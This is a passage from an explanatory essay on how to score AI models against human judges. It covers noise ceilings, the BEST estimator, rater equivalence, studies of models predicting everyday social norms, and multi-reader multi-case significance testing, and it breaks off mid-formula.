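The square root arises because two panels both add random variation when they are compared with each other, but only the panel adds it when compared with a perfect model. If each panel correlates at 0.8 with the true averages, the two panels correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. Psychologists call this weakening of correlations *attenuation*. The same rule applies to the 70–30 benchmark above, where the model's kappa of 0.40 is the square root of the people's 0.16.

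Larger panels are more reliable. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the *Spearman–Brown formula*. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a system that predicts how safe streets in Manchester and Huddersfield look to pedestrians. The researchers collected 3,669 ratings of 494 street images, about 7.4 per image. People disagreed so much that a single rating had a reliability of only 0.138. Under the formula, the average ratings have a reliability of 7.4 × 0.138 / (1 + 6.4 × 0.138) = 0.54, so no model could be expected to correlate with them above about 0.74. Raising that limit to 0.90 would take 27 ratings per image.

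A large panel can push the ceiling almost to 1 without making any individual judge more typical. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), which concerns tests of spoken English as a second language, 80 trained raters each scored the same 140 recordings. Pairs of raters correlated at only about 0.40 on average. A single rater's expected correlation with the average of all 80 was 0.60, and the ceiling was 0.99. A scoring program that reached 0.80 would clearly beat the average rater and still fall well short of the best possible score. (With so many raters, self-inclusion hardly matters. By the same formulas, counting a rater's own score in the average raises 0.60 to about 0.62.)

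Moral benchmarks rarely have 80 judges. For two-option verdicts, kappa can serve as a rough estimate of one judge's reliability. Shafiei and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.34 for judgments about what to do. At that level, the share of three annotators who chose an option would have a reliability of about 0.61, which would put the ceiling at 0.78.

### Working out the ceiling from a few votes

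The 70–30 example gave the true split, but in practice researchers see perhaps three or eight votes and have to estimate the split from them. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) considers the most direct approach, which is to treat the observed vote shares as the true ones. But with three judges drawn from a 70–30 population, the larger observed share averages 0.79, not 0.70. This is the same as the panel member's 0.79, because in both cases the majority includes the votes it is compared with.

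Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that, on average, this method never sets the ceiling too low. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of votes when opinion is lopsided, but only to the square root of that number when opinion is evenly divided. With three judges, an evenly divided dilemma looks like a 75–25 split on average, and with 50 judges it still looks like 56–44. For 10,000 photographs with about 50 labels each, Ushio and colleagues calculate an error of at most 0.3 percentage points, but people rarely disagree about what is in a photograph, so the error would shrink more slowly for moral dilemmas that divide judges.

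Neuroscientists estimate upper and lower bounds on the highest possible score. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) compare computer models with brain scans by testing whether pictures that produce similar activity in a volunteer's brain also have similar representations in the model. No model can match every volunteer perfectly, because the scans are noisy and brains differ. For the *upper noise ceiling*, they correlate each volunteer's results with the average of all volunteers. This is too high because the average includes that volunteer's own results. For the *lower noise ceiling*, they correlate each volunteer's results with the average of the others. This is too low because the average of a limited number of people only approximates the true average.

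The same two calculations work for votes. In the 70–30 population, with ties settled by a coin toss, they bracket the true ceiling of 0.70 as follows:

| Judges per dilemma | Lower noise ceiling | Upper noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.580 | 0.790 |
| Five | 0.614 | 0.746 |
| Nine | 0.650 | 0.718 |

Nili and colleagues suggest looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and for better measurements if it reaches a ceiling far below 1. But reaching the band means little with a small panel. The lower edge for three judges is 0.58, the score of one random person, so a model could enter the band and still be 12 points short of the best possible score. A later methods paper, *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, treats a model near the ceiling as one that can't be rejected with the available data, and says more data would be needed to reveal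 its remaining faults.

### The BEST estimator

Lourie and colleagues, who compiled the Scruples corpus of Reddit verdicts, try to estimate the ceiling itself rather than bounds on it. Their method, BEST ("Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus"), begins with an imaginary *oracle* that knows what share of the community would give each verdict on every anecdote, but not which members voted. The oracle gives the most likely verdict when it must choose one, and the true shares when it can give probabilities. No model can be expected to predict a random voter's verdict better than this, so the oracle's score serves as the ceiling.

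Nobody knows the true shares, so they have to be estimated. Lourie and colleagues assume that each vote is an independent draw from the anecdote's true shares, which makes the vote counts *multinomial*, and that the true shares vary across anecdotes according to a *Dirichlet distribution*, which has one positive number for each verdict. Large numbers mean that most anecdotes split in much the same way, and small numbers mean that most are close to unanimous. They fit these numbers to the votes in the whole dataset.

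The program then combines this general pattern with the votes on each anecdote. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, A and B, and the fitted numbers are 2 and 2. The program adds the votes for each verdict to its number. If three judges all choose A, the numbers become 5 and 2, and the best guess for A's true share is 5/7, or 71%. After 30 unanimous votes for A, it would be 32/34, or 94%. The raw share is 100% in both cases, so the method corrects for the tendency of small panels to overstate agreement.

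The oracle's score depends on the true shares, which are uncertain, so a single best guess isn't quite enough. The program draws a plausible set of shares for every anecdote, scores them against the actual votes as if they were the oracle's predictions, and repeats this 2,000 to 10,000 times. BEST reports the average, called the *posterior expected score*, as the ceiling.

Lourie and colleagues tested the method on simulated votes, for which they knew the oracle's real score. On data made to resemble the Reddit anecdotes, the estimate of its accuracy was off by 0.1%. The error rose to 1.1% when each anecdote had only three votes, and also when the true shares followed a mixture of Dirichlet distributions instead of a single one. These errors are small, but all three simulations kept the assumption that voters don't influence each other.

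The results on the real data, for the test portion of the corpus, are now mainly of historical interest:

| | Reddit anecdotes, F1 | Reddit anecdotes, cross-entropy | Pairs of actions, F1 | Pairs of actions, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with a Dirichlet output | 0.302 | 1.030 | 0.783 | 0.566 |
| People | 0.490 | – | 0.804 | – |
| BEST | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.846 | 0.498 |

F1 combines the share of a verdict's cases that a model finds with how often the model is right when it gives that verdict. The F1 score here is an average over the verdicts, so rare ones count as much as common ones. Cross-entropy penalises a model for assigning low probability to verdicts that people gave, so lower is better. RoBERTa, once a strong language model but far weaker than current ones, nearly matched people on pairs of short actions in 2021 but did badly on full anecdotes.

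On the anecdotes, people scored 0.49 against an estimated ceiling of 0.71, so a model could clearly outscore them and still have much room to improve at predicting the community's verdicts. The F1 ceiling isn't a strict limit, however. Lourie and colleagues note that naming the likeliest verdict isn't the best strategy for every metric, and a model might raise its F1 score by naming rare verdicts more often than the oracle does.

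BEST depends most on its assumptions when there are few votes, and other reasonable assumptions can give a very different ceiling. Inoshita (2026) examined this in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, using a large set of texts labeled for emotion by a median of three annotators per text. A classifier that sorted the texts into seven categories was wrong 38.8% of the time. The lowest possible error was 25.8% when estimated from raw vote shares and 39.1% when estimated with a method designed for small samples. The classifier could still improve by 13 points if the first estimate is right, but its error is already below the minimum given by the second.

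Inoshita sensibly treats a model that scores above its ceiling as a sign of a problem with the estimate or the data, not as a superhuman result. One possible cause is using the same annotators to set the ceiling and to score the model, so Inoshita splits them into two groups. Counting careless labeling as real disagreement also sets the ceiling too low, which makes a model look closer to perfect than it is. Across the estimators and corrections, the unavoidable share of the classifier's errors ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. Inoshita considers it safe to claim only that at least about a third of the errors are unavoidable. A moral benchmark with three judges per dilemma could hardly support a more exact claim.

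### Scores expressed as a number of people

Resnick and colleagues ask how many people one would have to consult to do as well as the model, so they avoid estimating the ceiling. They originally called this number *survey equivalence* and now call it *rater equivalence*.

To calculate it, they set aside one judge's votes as the reference. They combine the votes of k other judges into a single answer per item, score this answer against the reference, and average over many ways of choosing the judges. Repeating this for increasing k gives a *power curve*. They score the model against the same references, and its rater equivalence is the k at which the curve reaches the model's score.

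In the 70–30 population, one person scores 0.580 against a random reference judge. Panels that decide by majority score 0.614 with three people, 0.635 with five and 0.660 with nine. A model that scores 0.635 therefore matches a five-person panel, so its rater equivalence is five. A model that always gives the more common answer scores 0.70, which no finite panel reaches, so its rater equivalence is infinite. Scores rise more slowly as panels grow, so near the ceiling a small error in a model's score causes a large error in its rater equivalence.

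Results vary widely across three published datasets. A program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was worth 7.63 people, but this estimate has a wide margin of error because the curve is flat there. A program that judged the credibility of news events was worth 0.48 people. Asking one person about fewer than half of the events and using the overall average for the rest would match it. For pairs of images posted on Reddit, the site's votes predicted which image a person would prefer about as well as asking 2.39 people, even though most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes.

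These figures depend on how the researchers combine the panel's votes. A bad method makes the panel look weaker and the model look better. Suppose a panel of one says yes, and the researchers predict that everybody will say yes. A metric like cross-entropy penalizes that prediction heavily whenever the next person says no. With this naive method, the Reddit votes appeared to be worth 11.41 people. The figure of 2.39 comes from a method that learns from the rest of the data how the next judge usually votes after a given pattern of votes. If the next judge said yes on 90% of the other items with two yeses and a no, the method predicts yes with a probability of 90%.

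Rater equivalence suits moral advice fairly well, since someone with a dilemma might ask one friend or three. But it treats people as interchangeable. A model equivalent to five people on average could still poorly predict what one part of the population thinks, and Resnick and colleagues recommend separate calculations for groups whose judgments differ.

### Judges who copy one another, and judges from elsewhere

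BEST and rater equivalence both assume that judges vote independently, which Reddit's voters may not do, even though the reply box comes before the other comments. In the extreme case, the first voter on every 70–30 dilemma would answer honestly and seven others would copy that answer, giving every dilemma eight identical votes. The ceiling calculated from the vote shares would then be 1.00, and BEST's estimate would be close to that, because it fits its general pattern to the same unanimous votes. But the real ceiling would still be 0.70, because no model can predict whether the first voter came from the 70% or the 30%.

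A perfect model would then appear to have 30 points left to gain. The copying voters would also predict each other perfectly, so the model's rater equivalence would be less than one person. Ordinary influence between voters is much weaker, but it has the same kind of effect, so ceilings and human baselines from a forum are probably too high. This makes models look worse compared with people than they are.

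A ceiling also applies only to the population that supplied the votes, and to models that have no information about the individual judge. Suppose the 70% is an average of two equally large groups, with 95% of older people and 45% of younger people choosing A. A model that is told the reference judge's group can answer A for older judges and B for younger ones. It will then score (0.95 + 0.55)/2 = 0.75, which is above the 0.70 ceiling for models without that information. If the benchmark's judges had all been young, the ceiling would have been 0.55, and a model that always answered A would have scored 0.45.

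Even the same kind of people can set a different ceiling if they see different material. For the photographs that Ushio and colleagues examined, the lowest possible error estimated from people's votes was higher than the error an image-recognition model had achieved. The benchmark's official labels were in effect based on the full-size photographs, but the people had voted on shrunken versions that they found harder to make out, so their votes measured the difficulty of a different task. A ceiling from people who read one-paragraph summaries of dilemmas could be just as misleading for a model scored against people who read the whole story.

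### Dividing a score by its ceiling

Researchers often report a model's score as a percentage of the ceiling. Parkinson and colleagues found that their system's predictions correlated with the pedestrians' average ratings at 0.262. They describe this as 35% of the ceiling of 0.737, which seems poor.

But consider how a person would have done. If one new person rated each image, these ratings would correlate with the existing averages at √(0.138 × 0.54), or about 0.27. That is 37% of the ceiling. The system was thus about as good as asking one passer-by per image. (A single person who rated all the images might do somewhat better, because being consistently harsh or lenient doesn't lower a correlation.)

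Human performance, as a percentage of the ceiling, varies across benchmarks. It is 37% for the street images and about 61% for the speaking test, where one rater scores 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.99. In the 70–30 population it is 83%, and a coin toss gets 71%. A model at 80% of its ceiling would be far better than a typical person on the first two and slightly worse on the third. Any error in the ceiling also affects the percentage, and Inoshita's results show that the error can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. It is safer to report the model's score, the human baseline and the ceiling together, which for the street images are 0.262, about 0.27 and 0.737.

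## Why a model can agree with the average better than almost any person does

In the 70–30 population, a model that always gives the more common answer beats a randomly chosen person by 12 points. When judges give ratings instead of verdicts, a model that predicts their average can lead by much more, and can even appear to outdo every person in a study.

### 555 people and 555 everyday scenarios

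Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) reported a result of this kind in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. Their human ratings came from a survey of 555 Americans, recruited online in January 2023. The survey combined 37 behaviours, such as crying, flirting or reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus or a church, to make 555 scenarios. Each participant rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The paper reports about 40 ratings per scenario, although 555 people giving 50 ratings each should have produced an average of 50. The questions are more about manners than morals, but the same scoring could apply to any ratings of conduct.

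The team asked four language models to estimate the average rating that Americans would give each scenario, to two decimal places. They asked each model every question five times and averaged the answers. The score is the *mean absolute error*, the average distance from the group's average rating. The group's average for kissing at the movies was 4.57, so someone who rated it 7 would have an error of 2.43 on that scenario.

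| Model | People outperformed | People outperformed, rounded answers | Error | Error, rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI retired in 2025, came closer to the average than all 555 people. The people could answer only in whole numbers, so the team also rounded the models' estimates, and then two people beat GPT-4.5. (The paper's abstract gives the unrounded 100% for GPT-4.5 next to the rounded figures for the other three.)

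Models with these scores can still make odd mistakes. People rated reading in class 7.89 on average, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated it about 2.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.0. Perhaps the participants were thinking of textbooks, while the models' ratings reflect secretly reading a novel during the lesson.

### Comparing a prediction with an opinion

The people in the survey gave their own ratings of each behaviour and were not asked to guess the average. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that the comparison is still meaningful. They think that when people rate how appropriate a behaviour is, they mostly report what they believe the shared norm to be, and only in small part their personal preference. If so, each person is estimating the same thing as the model.

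This is plausible for some of the scenarios. Someone who says that belching at a job interview is inappropriate is surely thinking of how other people would react. But suppose Anna would give kissing at the movies a 2 and knows that most people would give it about a 5. Her rating is then about three points from the average, so the score counts her minority opinion as ignorance of the norm.

People do seem to distinguish their own view from the general view when researchers ask about both. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, showed 2,046 Americans short statements and asked whether they agreed and whether they thought most other people would. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 86% agreed, but 95% expected most others to agree. If people's own answers were estimates of the general view, these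 shares should be about the same. The statements aren't about etiquette, so the evidence is indirect.

The defence also implies that disagreement about appropriateness is mostly error. That may be tolerable for judgements about chewing gum on a bus, but it is much harder to accept for moral dilemmas, where a person may know what most people think and believe the majority is wrong.

### Why one opinion is usually far from the average

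A simple model shows how much the difference in task matters. Suppose people's ratings of a scenario follow a normal distribution around the population's average, with standard deviation σ, the spread of opinion. The expected distance between one person's rating and the average is

σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

Suppose a predictor's estimates also miss the average by normally distributed amounts, but with a standard deviation of only σ/2. Its expected error is 0.40σ, half that of a typical person. Someone who asked four random people and averaged their ratings would do equally well, because averaging four independent ratings halves the standard deviation. So a predictor can be this accurate without having a better view of what is appropriate, or any view at all.

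The percentage of people that a model beats makes this advantage look even larger. On a single scenario, luck matters a great deal, and a person whose opinion happens to be near the average will beat a good predictor. Over 50 scenarios the luck mostly cancels out. If everybody is equally typical and their deviations are independent from one scenario to the next, one person's average error over 50 scenarios has a standard deviation of only about 0.085σ, so nearly everyone ends up close to 0.80σ. A predictor that is slightly better than that will then beat almost all of them:

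| Size of the predictor's errors | Average error | Closer than a random person on one scenario | People outperformed over 50 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.80σ | 50% | about 50% |
| 0.8σ | 0.64σ | 57% | about 97% |
| 0.5σ | 0.40σ | 70% | over 99.99% |

With errors of 0.8σ, the predictor is closer to the average than a given person is on only 57% of scenarios, yet it outperforms about 97% of people on the full test. If each person had rated 500 scenarios, it would outperform nearly 100% of them. The percentile therefore depends on the length of the test as well as on the predictor.

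In the real study, the published median standard error of the human averages was 0.32, which with 40 ratings implies that individual opinions had a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. A typical participant's error should then be roughly 1.6, against 0.68 for GPT-4.5. If the model's errors are roughly normal, their standard deviation is 0.85, somewhat less than half that of the human opinions. Even a perfect predictor would have an average error of about 0.26, because the human averages come from limited samples.

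After subtracting that random error, GPT-4.5 estimates the norm about as well as the average rating of six people would, and Claude Sonnet 4 about as well as four. This comparison uses the same idea as rater equivalence, and it sounds less impressive than "better than all 555". It may still overstate GPT-4.5's accuracy, because the model's worst error, 4.7 points for waving to a friend in one's own room, is far too large for a normal distribution with that standard deviation.

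Real people also differ in how typical they are. Under the simple model, Claude Sonnet 4's rounded answers should have beaten practically everyone, but 4% of the participants did better. Presumably some people are consistently close to the average, while others are strict or lenient about everything.

Human answers define what is correct on the test, but being human mostly doesn't bring a person close to the average. Participants' only built-in advantage is self-inclusion bias, because their own ratings count toward the average. With 40 ratings per scenario, this reduces a participant's error by only about 2.5%. Häggström (2025) therefore overstates the advantage in the blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms* by describing the test as "rigged in favor of humans". Häggström is more convincing in distinguishing between knowing a norm and being inclined to follow it, and the test measures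 only the knowledge.

### When people predict the average too

Four members of the same team gave people the same task as the model in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026). They asked 320 people to estimate the American average for the same 555 scenarios and compared their estimates with those of six language models. The models were clearly more accurate than the average person, so their lead in the first study didn't come only from the difference in instructions.

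People were asked to estimate an average, but they often gave extreme answers, as if the behaviour were simply right or wrong. This somewhat supports the earlier defence, since people apparently approach the two tasks in similar ways. It also suggests that part of their error came from how they used the scale. Someone may know that almost everybody approves of a behaviour and answer 9, when the average is 7.7 because a few people disapprove.

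Combining many people's estimates made them much better because people made different mistakes. It helped little with the models, whose mistakes were similar. Groups that included both people and models did substantially better than groups of only people or only models.

The arithmetic of averages explains this pattern. If k estimators have errors of equal variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then their average has an error variance of

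s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

In the 2025 study, the correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.49. Random error in the human averages, which affects every model's score alike, accounts for roughly 0.1 of this. At a correlation of 0.49, averaging four equally good models reduces the standard deviation of their error by 21%, and adding more models can't bring the reduction above 30%. Averaging the judgments of four people with independent errors reduces it by 50%, and averaging those of a hundred reduces it by 90%.

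The formula also shows why a mixed group does well. If a model is exactly as accurate as a panel of four people, and its errors are unrelated to theirs, the average of the two is as accurate as a panel of eight. Adding a second model that shares the first one's mistakes would improve accuracy much less. A model can therefore be more accurate than nearly every individual and still be a poor substitute for a group of people.

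### The same test in 90 societies

A larger study from the same group shows that the averaging advantage isn't automatic. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used ratings of 150 scenarios by 25,422 people in 90 societies, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. They asked four models to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario. The researchers scored each person against the average of the other respondents in the same society, so that people's own ratings didn't inflate their scores.

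| Model | Correlation with a society's averages | Spread of estimates relative to those averages | Average error | People outperformed, mean of 90 societies | Lowest and highest society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.68 | 82% | 17% and 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 1.51 | 0.85 | 58% | 4% and 99% |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 1.58 | 0.87 | 55% | 5% and 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 1.42 | 0.93 | 46% | 2% and 92% |

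The same version of GPT-5 had beaten 99% of people in the earlier American study. Here it beats 55% on average and no more than 94% in any society, including the United States. The scenarios, samples and scales differ, so no single cause can explain the whole drop. But GPT-5's estimates were clearly too extreme, varying 1.58 times as much across scenarios as people's averages did, and too strict by 0.32 points on average. A predictor benefits from the averaging advantage only if its estimates are close to the average.

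Claude Opus 4.6 beats more people than any other model does, even though its correlation with the averages is no higher than GPT-5.4's. Its estimates are less exaggerated and less strict. Rescaling GPT-5's answers towards the middle would probably put it ahead of many more people, without adding any information about norms. Eriksson and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as a ranking of the models' capabilities, partly because the models ran with different reasoning settings.

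A model can also agree with a society's average better than most of its members do while capturing little of how that society differs from others. For each scenario, the researchers correlated the models' estimates with the survey averages across societies. The mean correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33, although random error in the survey would have allowed about 0.90. The estimated differences between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. GPT-5 identified the stricter societies fairly well for kissing (0.62) and flirting (0.58), but hardly at all for talking (0.07). No model reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic.

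A high score within one society may thus come mainly from predicting views that people hold nearly everywhere, such as that shouting is worse than reading. The survey's averages are also imperfect, since 70% of respondents in a typical society were students. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 to predict students' ratings, its predictions of the differences between societies hardly improved.

### Scoring against experts

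Strimling and colleagues drew the reference from the same people whom the models had to beat, while Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, drew it from other people. Their test describes 12 awkward work situations, each with four possible responses, and asks which response is best and which is worst. In one situation, two team members are arguing heatedly about how to do a task. They could ask an uninvolved colleague to mediate or put off the discussion, or one of them could try to argue the other down or insist on the better solution.

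The answer key comes from 109 team-development consultants, who rated how effective each response would be. A test-taker gains a point for each best or worst response that matches the key and loses a point for choosing the exact opposite, so scores run from −24 to 24. The people and the chatbots got essentially the same question. The key isn't public, so the chatbots are very unlikely to have memorised it.

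The 276 applicants for pilot training who took the test averaged 14.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4 over ten attempts, about 1.6 standard deviations above the applicants' mean. Microsoft's Copilot scored 17.5 and an assistant from You.com 16.8. ChatGPT, at 14.5, and Gemini, at 13.9, did not differ significantly from the applicants.

An outside answer key removes self-inclusion bias and the difference in task, but not the averaging advantage. In the study by Mittelstädt and colleagues, the key is the consensus of 109 consultants, and an individual consultant would presumably disagree with it on some situations. The study gives no scores for individual consultants, so it doesn't show that Claude gives better advice than one of them would. That missing comparison also matters for claims that AI outperforms doctors. The applicants were 21 or 22 years old on average and the consultants about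 50. Some of the points the applicants lost may reflect differences between generations and professions in what counts as good teamwork.

Here too the chatbots made similar mistakes. In one situation, the five chatbots never picked the experts' best response in a total of 50 attempts, although 59% of the applicants did. In another, the chatbots picked the experts' best response 90% of the time and the applicants 26%. The chatbots' ratings of the responses' effectiveness correlated with one another at 0.81 to 0.98, and with the experts' ratings at 0.78 to 0.87.

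### Treating the model as one more respondent

Nguyen and colleagues went the other way and gave 35 models the same two questions as their human participants. They used 4,407 statements, from "A grain of sand is very small" to aphorisms about success. Each person judged 50 statements, and each statement got about 23 human ratings. A model's *consensus* score is the share of statements on which its own answer matches the human majority. Its *awareness* score is the share on which it correctly predicts that majority. The final score, which the paper calls commonsensicality, is the geometric mean of the two:

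commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

This time, 25 of the 35 models scored below the human median. The best model, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and beat 64.5% of the participants, while Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third. Self-inclusion bias helped the participants, but an alternative score that addresses it gave similar results.

Asking models for their own opinions reduces the averaging advantage in one respect, because a model then loses points for an unusual opinion, just as a person does. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree, so it lost points on consensus and gained them on awareness. However, the models' own answers matched their predictions of what most people would say about 90% of the time, so their "own view" was usually also their prediction.

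Yes-or-no questions also leave a model less room to beat a typical person when most people agree. If every statement splits people 80–20, a typical person matches the majority 80% of the time. A model has to identify the majority on more than 80% of the statements to do better, and most of these models evidently fell short of the equivalent threshold. They date mostly from 2022 to 2024, and a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a score 8.6 points higher. Current models might well do better, so we can't attribute the contrast with the norms studies to the method alone.

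The models' commonsensicality scores had little to do with which models people prefer. Among 24 models rated on LMArena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers side by side, the correlation between rating and commonsensicality was 0.22, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that users' preferences did not depend mainly on whether a model agreed with the majority.

### Changing a few words

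All of these scores depend on the model still agreeing with people when the questions change. Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios from published psychology studies correlated with people's at 0.95. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this agreement holds by changing a few words in each of 30 such scenarios, in one case a single letter, so that the sentence looked almost the same but meant something quite different.

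The researchers randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions, ten times each. Some of the average ratings were as follows:

| Original and new wording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
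| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbour / mosquito | −2.36 / 1.22 | −3.47 / −3.28 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original wording, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the new wording. The rewording moved people's average ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. Centaur, a version of the model Llama 3.1 trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25 points. The original Llama moved by 1.18, so the extra training didn't help much here.

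The fall in correlation somewhat exaggerates the change. Every act in the original scenarios was clearly good or clearly bad, with human averages all about two points or more from the midpoint, so a model could reach a very high correlation just by telling good acts from bad ones. After the rewording, 28 of the 30 human averages were within two points of the midpoint, so a high correlation was harder to reach. But this narrower range can't explain why GPT-4o-mini condemned someone for shutting out a mosquito.

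Schröder and colleagues argue that language models generalise to similar strings of words more than to similar meanings, and that the original scenarios may have been in the training data. The four models they tested are now old, and two of them reacted noticeably more to the new meanings than the others. Newer models would probably handle many of these sentences correctly, but familiarity with published dilemmas could still raise their scores on a benchmark built from them.

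The averages and standard deviations for GPT-4o-mini and the human participants show that the model lost its averaging advantage when the scenarios were reworded. On the original scenarios, GPT-4o-mini's average error was about 0.9 points, compared with roughly 1.3 for a typical person under the normal model. On the reworded ones, a typical person's error rose to about 1.8 because people disagreed more, but GPT-4o-mini's rose to 2.8.

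## Testing one model against a sample of judges and a sample of dilemmas

The judges and dilemmas in a study are both samples, so a claim that a model does better than people in general has to allow for variation in both. If Strimling and colleagues had recruited a different 555 Americans, the average ratings would hardly have changed. But Shafiei and colleagues had only three annotators, and a different three might have agreed noticeably more or less with each other or with a model. The confidence intervals in the Danish benchmark allow for a different draw of dilemmas but not for different guests.

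Radiologists face the same problem when they test a new kind of scan. They want to know whether it helps doctors in general with patients in general, but they can study only a few doctors and perhaps a hundred patients. They usually run a *multi-reader multi-case* study, in which several doctors read scans from the same patients and the analysis accounts for chance in the selection of both doctors and patients.

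*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) works through one such study, by Carolyn Van Dyke. It compared two kinds of MRI scan for detecting a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. Five radiologists looked at both kinds of scan for all 114 patients, 45 of whom had a tear, and rated each patient from 1 (definitely no tear) to 5 (definitely a tear). A radiologist's score is the *AUC*, the probability that a random patient with a tear gets a higher rating than a random patient without one, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ratings. The radiologists averaged 0.941 with one kind of scan and 0.897 with the other, a difference of 0.044.

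### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette proposed what became a standard way to analyse such data in *Hypothesis testing of diagnostic accuracy for multiple readers and multiple tests* (1995). They write the score of reader j with scan type i as a sum:

score_ij = μ + τ_i + R_j + (τR)_ij + ε_ij

The same model works for two chatbots if researchers score each chatbot against each judge separately, as Resnick and colleagues recommend.

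| Term | Two kinds of scan | Two chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Overall average score | Overall average agreement |
| τ_i | How much scan type i raises or lowers scores | How much better or worse chatbot i agrees with people |
| R_j | How skilled reader j is | How easy judge j is to agree with |
| (τR)_ij | How much scan type i suits reader j in particular | How much chatbot i's outlook suits judge j in particular |
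| ε_ij | Luck in which patients took part, plus reader j's inconsistency | Luck in which dilemmas came up, plus judge j's inconsistency |

The errors ε are correlated, because all five radiologists saw the same patients. If the sample happened to include many obvious tears, every score would be too high. The model therefore has three covariances. Cov1 is the covariance between one reader's errors with the two scan types, Cov2 is between two readers' errors with the same scan type, and Cov3 is between two readers' errors with different scan types. With r readers, the variance of the difference between the two averages is

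(2/r) × [σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

Here σ²_TR is the variance of the (τR) term and σ²_ε is the variance of the errors. R_j doesn't appear because every radiologist used both kinds of scan, so a skilled radiologist raises both averages equally.

In the aorta study, σ²_TR is 0.00020, σ²_ε is 0.00080, Cov1 is 0.00035 and Cov2 − Cov3 is 0.000105. These values give a standard error of about 0.021 for the difference. The difference is 0.044, or 2.1 times its standard error, and the p-value is 0.0517, slightly above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

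This calculation treats the readers as *random*, meaning that the five radiologists represent a wider population. If the conclusion is only about these five, the readers are *fixed*, and σ²_TR drops out of the formula. The standard error then falls to 0.019 and the p-value to about 0.02. So there is significant evidence that one kind of scan was better for these five radiologists, but not quite enough to say the same of radiologists in general.

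Dilemmas can also be treated as fixed or random. If they are fixed, researchers could conclude only that people like these judges would agree more with one chatbot on this set of questions. That might be enough for a licensing exam that always used the same questions, but a benchmark's dilemmas normally represent the many others that users might bring. Hillis and Schartz complain that authors too often fail to say which populations their conclusions cover.

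### Why five readers count for more than four degrees of freedom

If researchers knew the standard error exactly, a ratio above 1.96 would be significant at the 5% level. But they have to estimate it, partly from the differences among five people, so the threshold is higher. How much higher depends on the *degrees of freedom*, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind the estimate.

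Obuchowski and Rockette originally used r − 1 degrees of freedom to compare two tests. With five readers, that gives four and a threshold of 2.78, which turned out to be far too strict. *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, part of an online textbook, describes a simulation of 2,000 studies in which the two tests were equally good. A valid method should have produced a significant difference in about 100 of them, but the original method produced none.

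The statistician Stephen Hillis proposed a replacement, which fixed the problem in that simulation:

degrees of freedom = (r − 1) × [(MS + r(Cov2 − Cov3)) / MS]²

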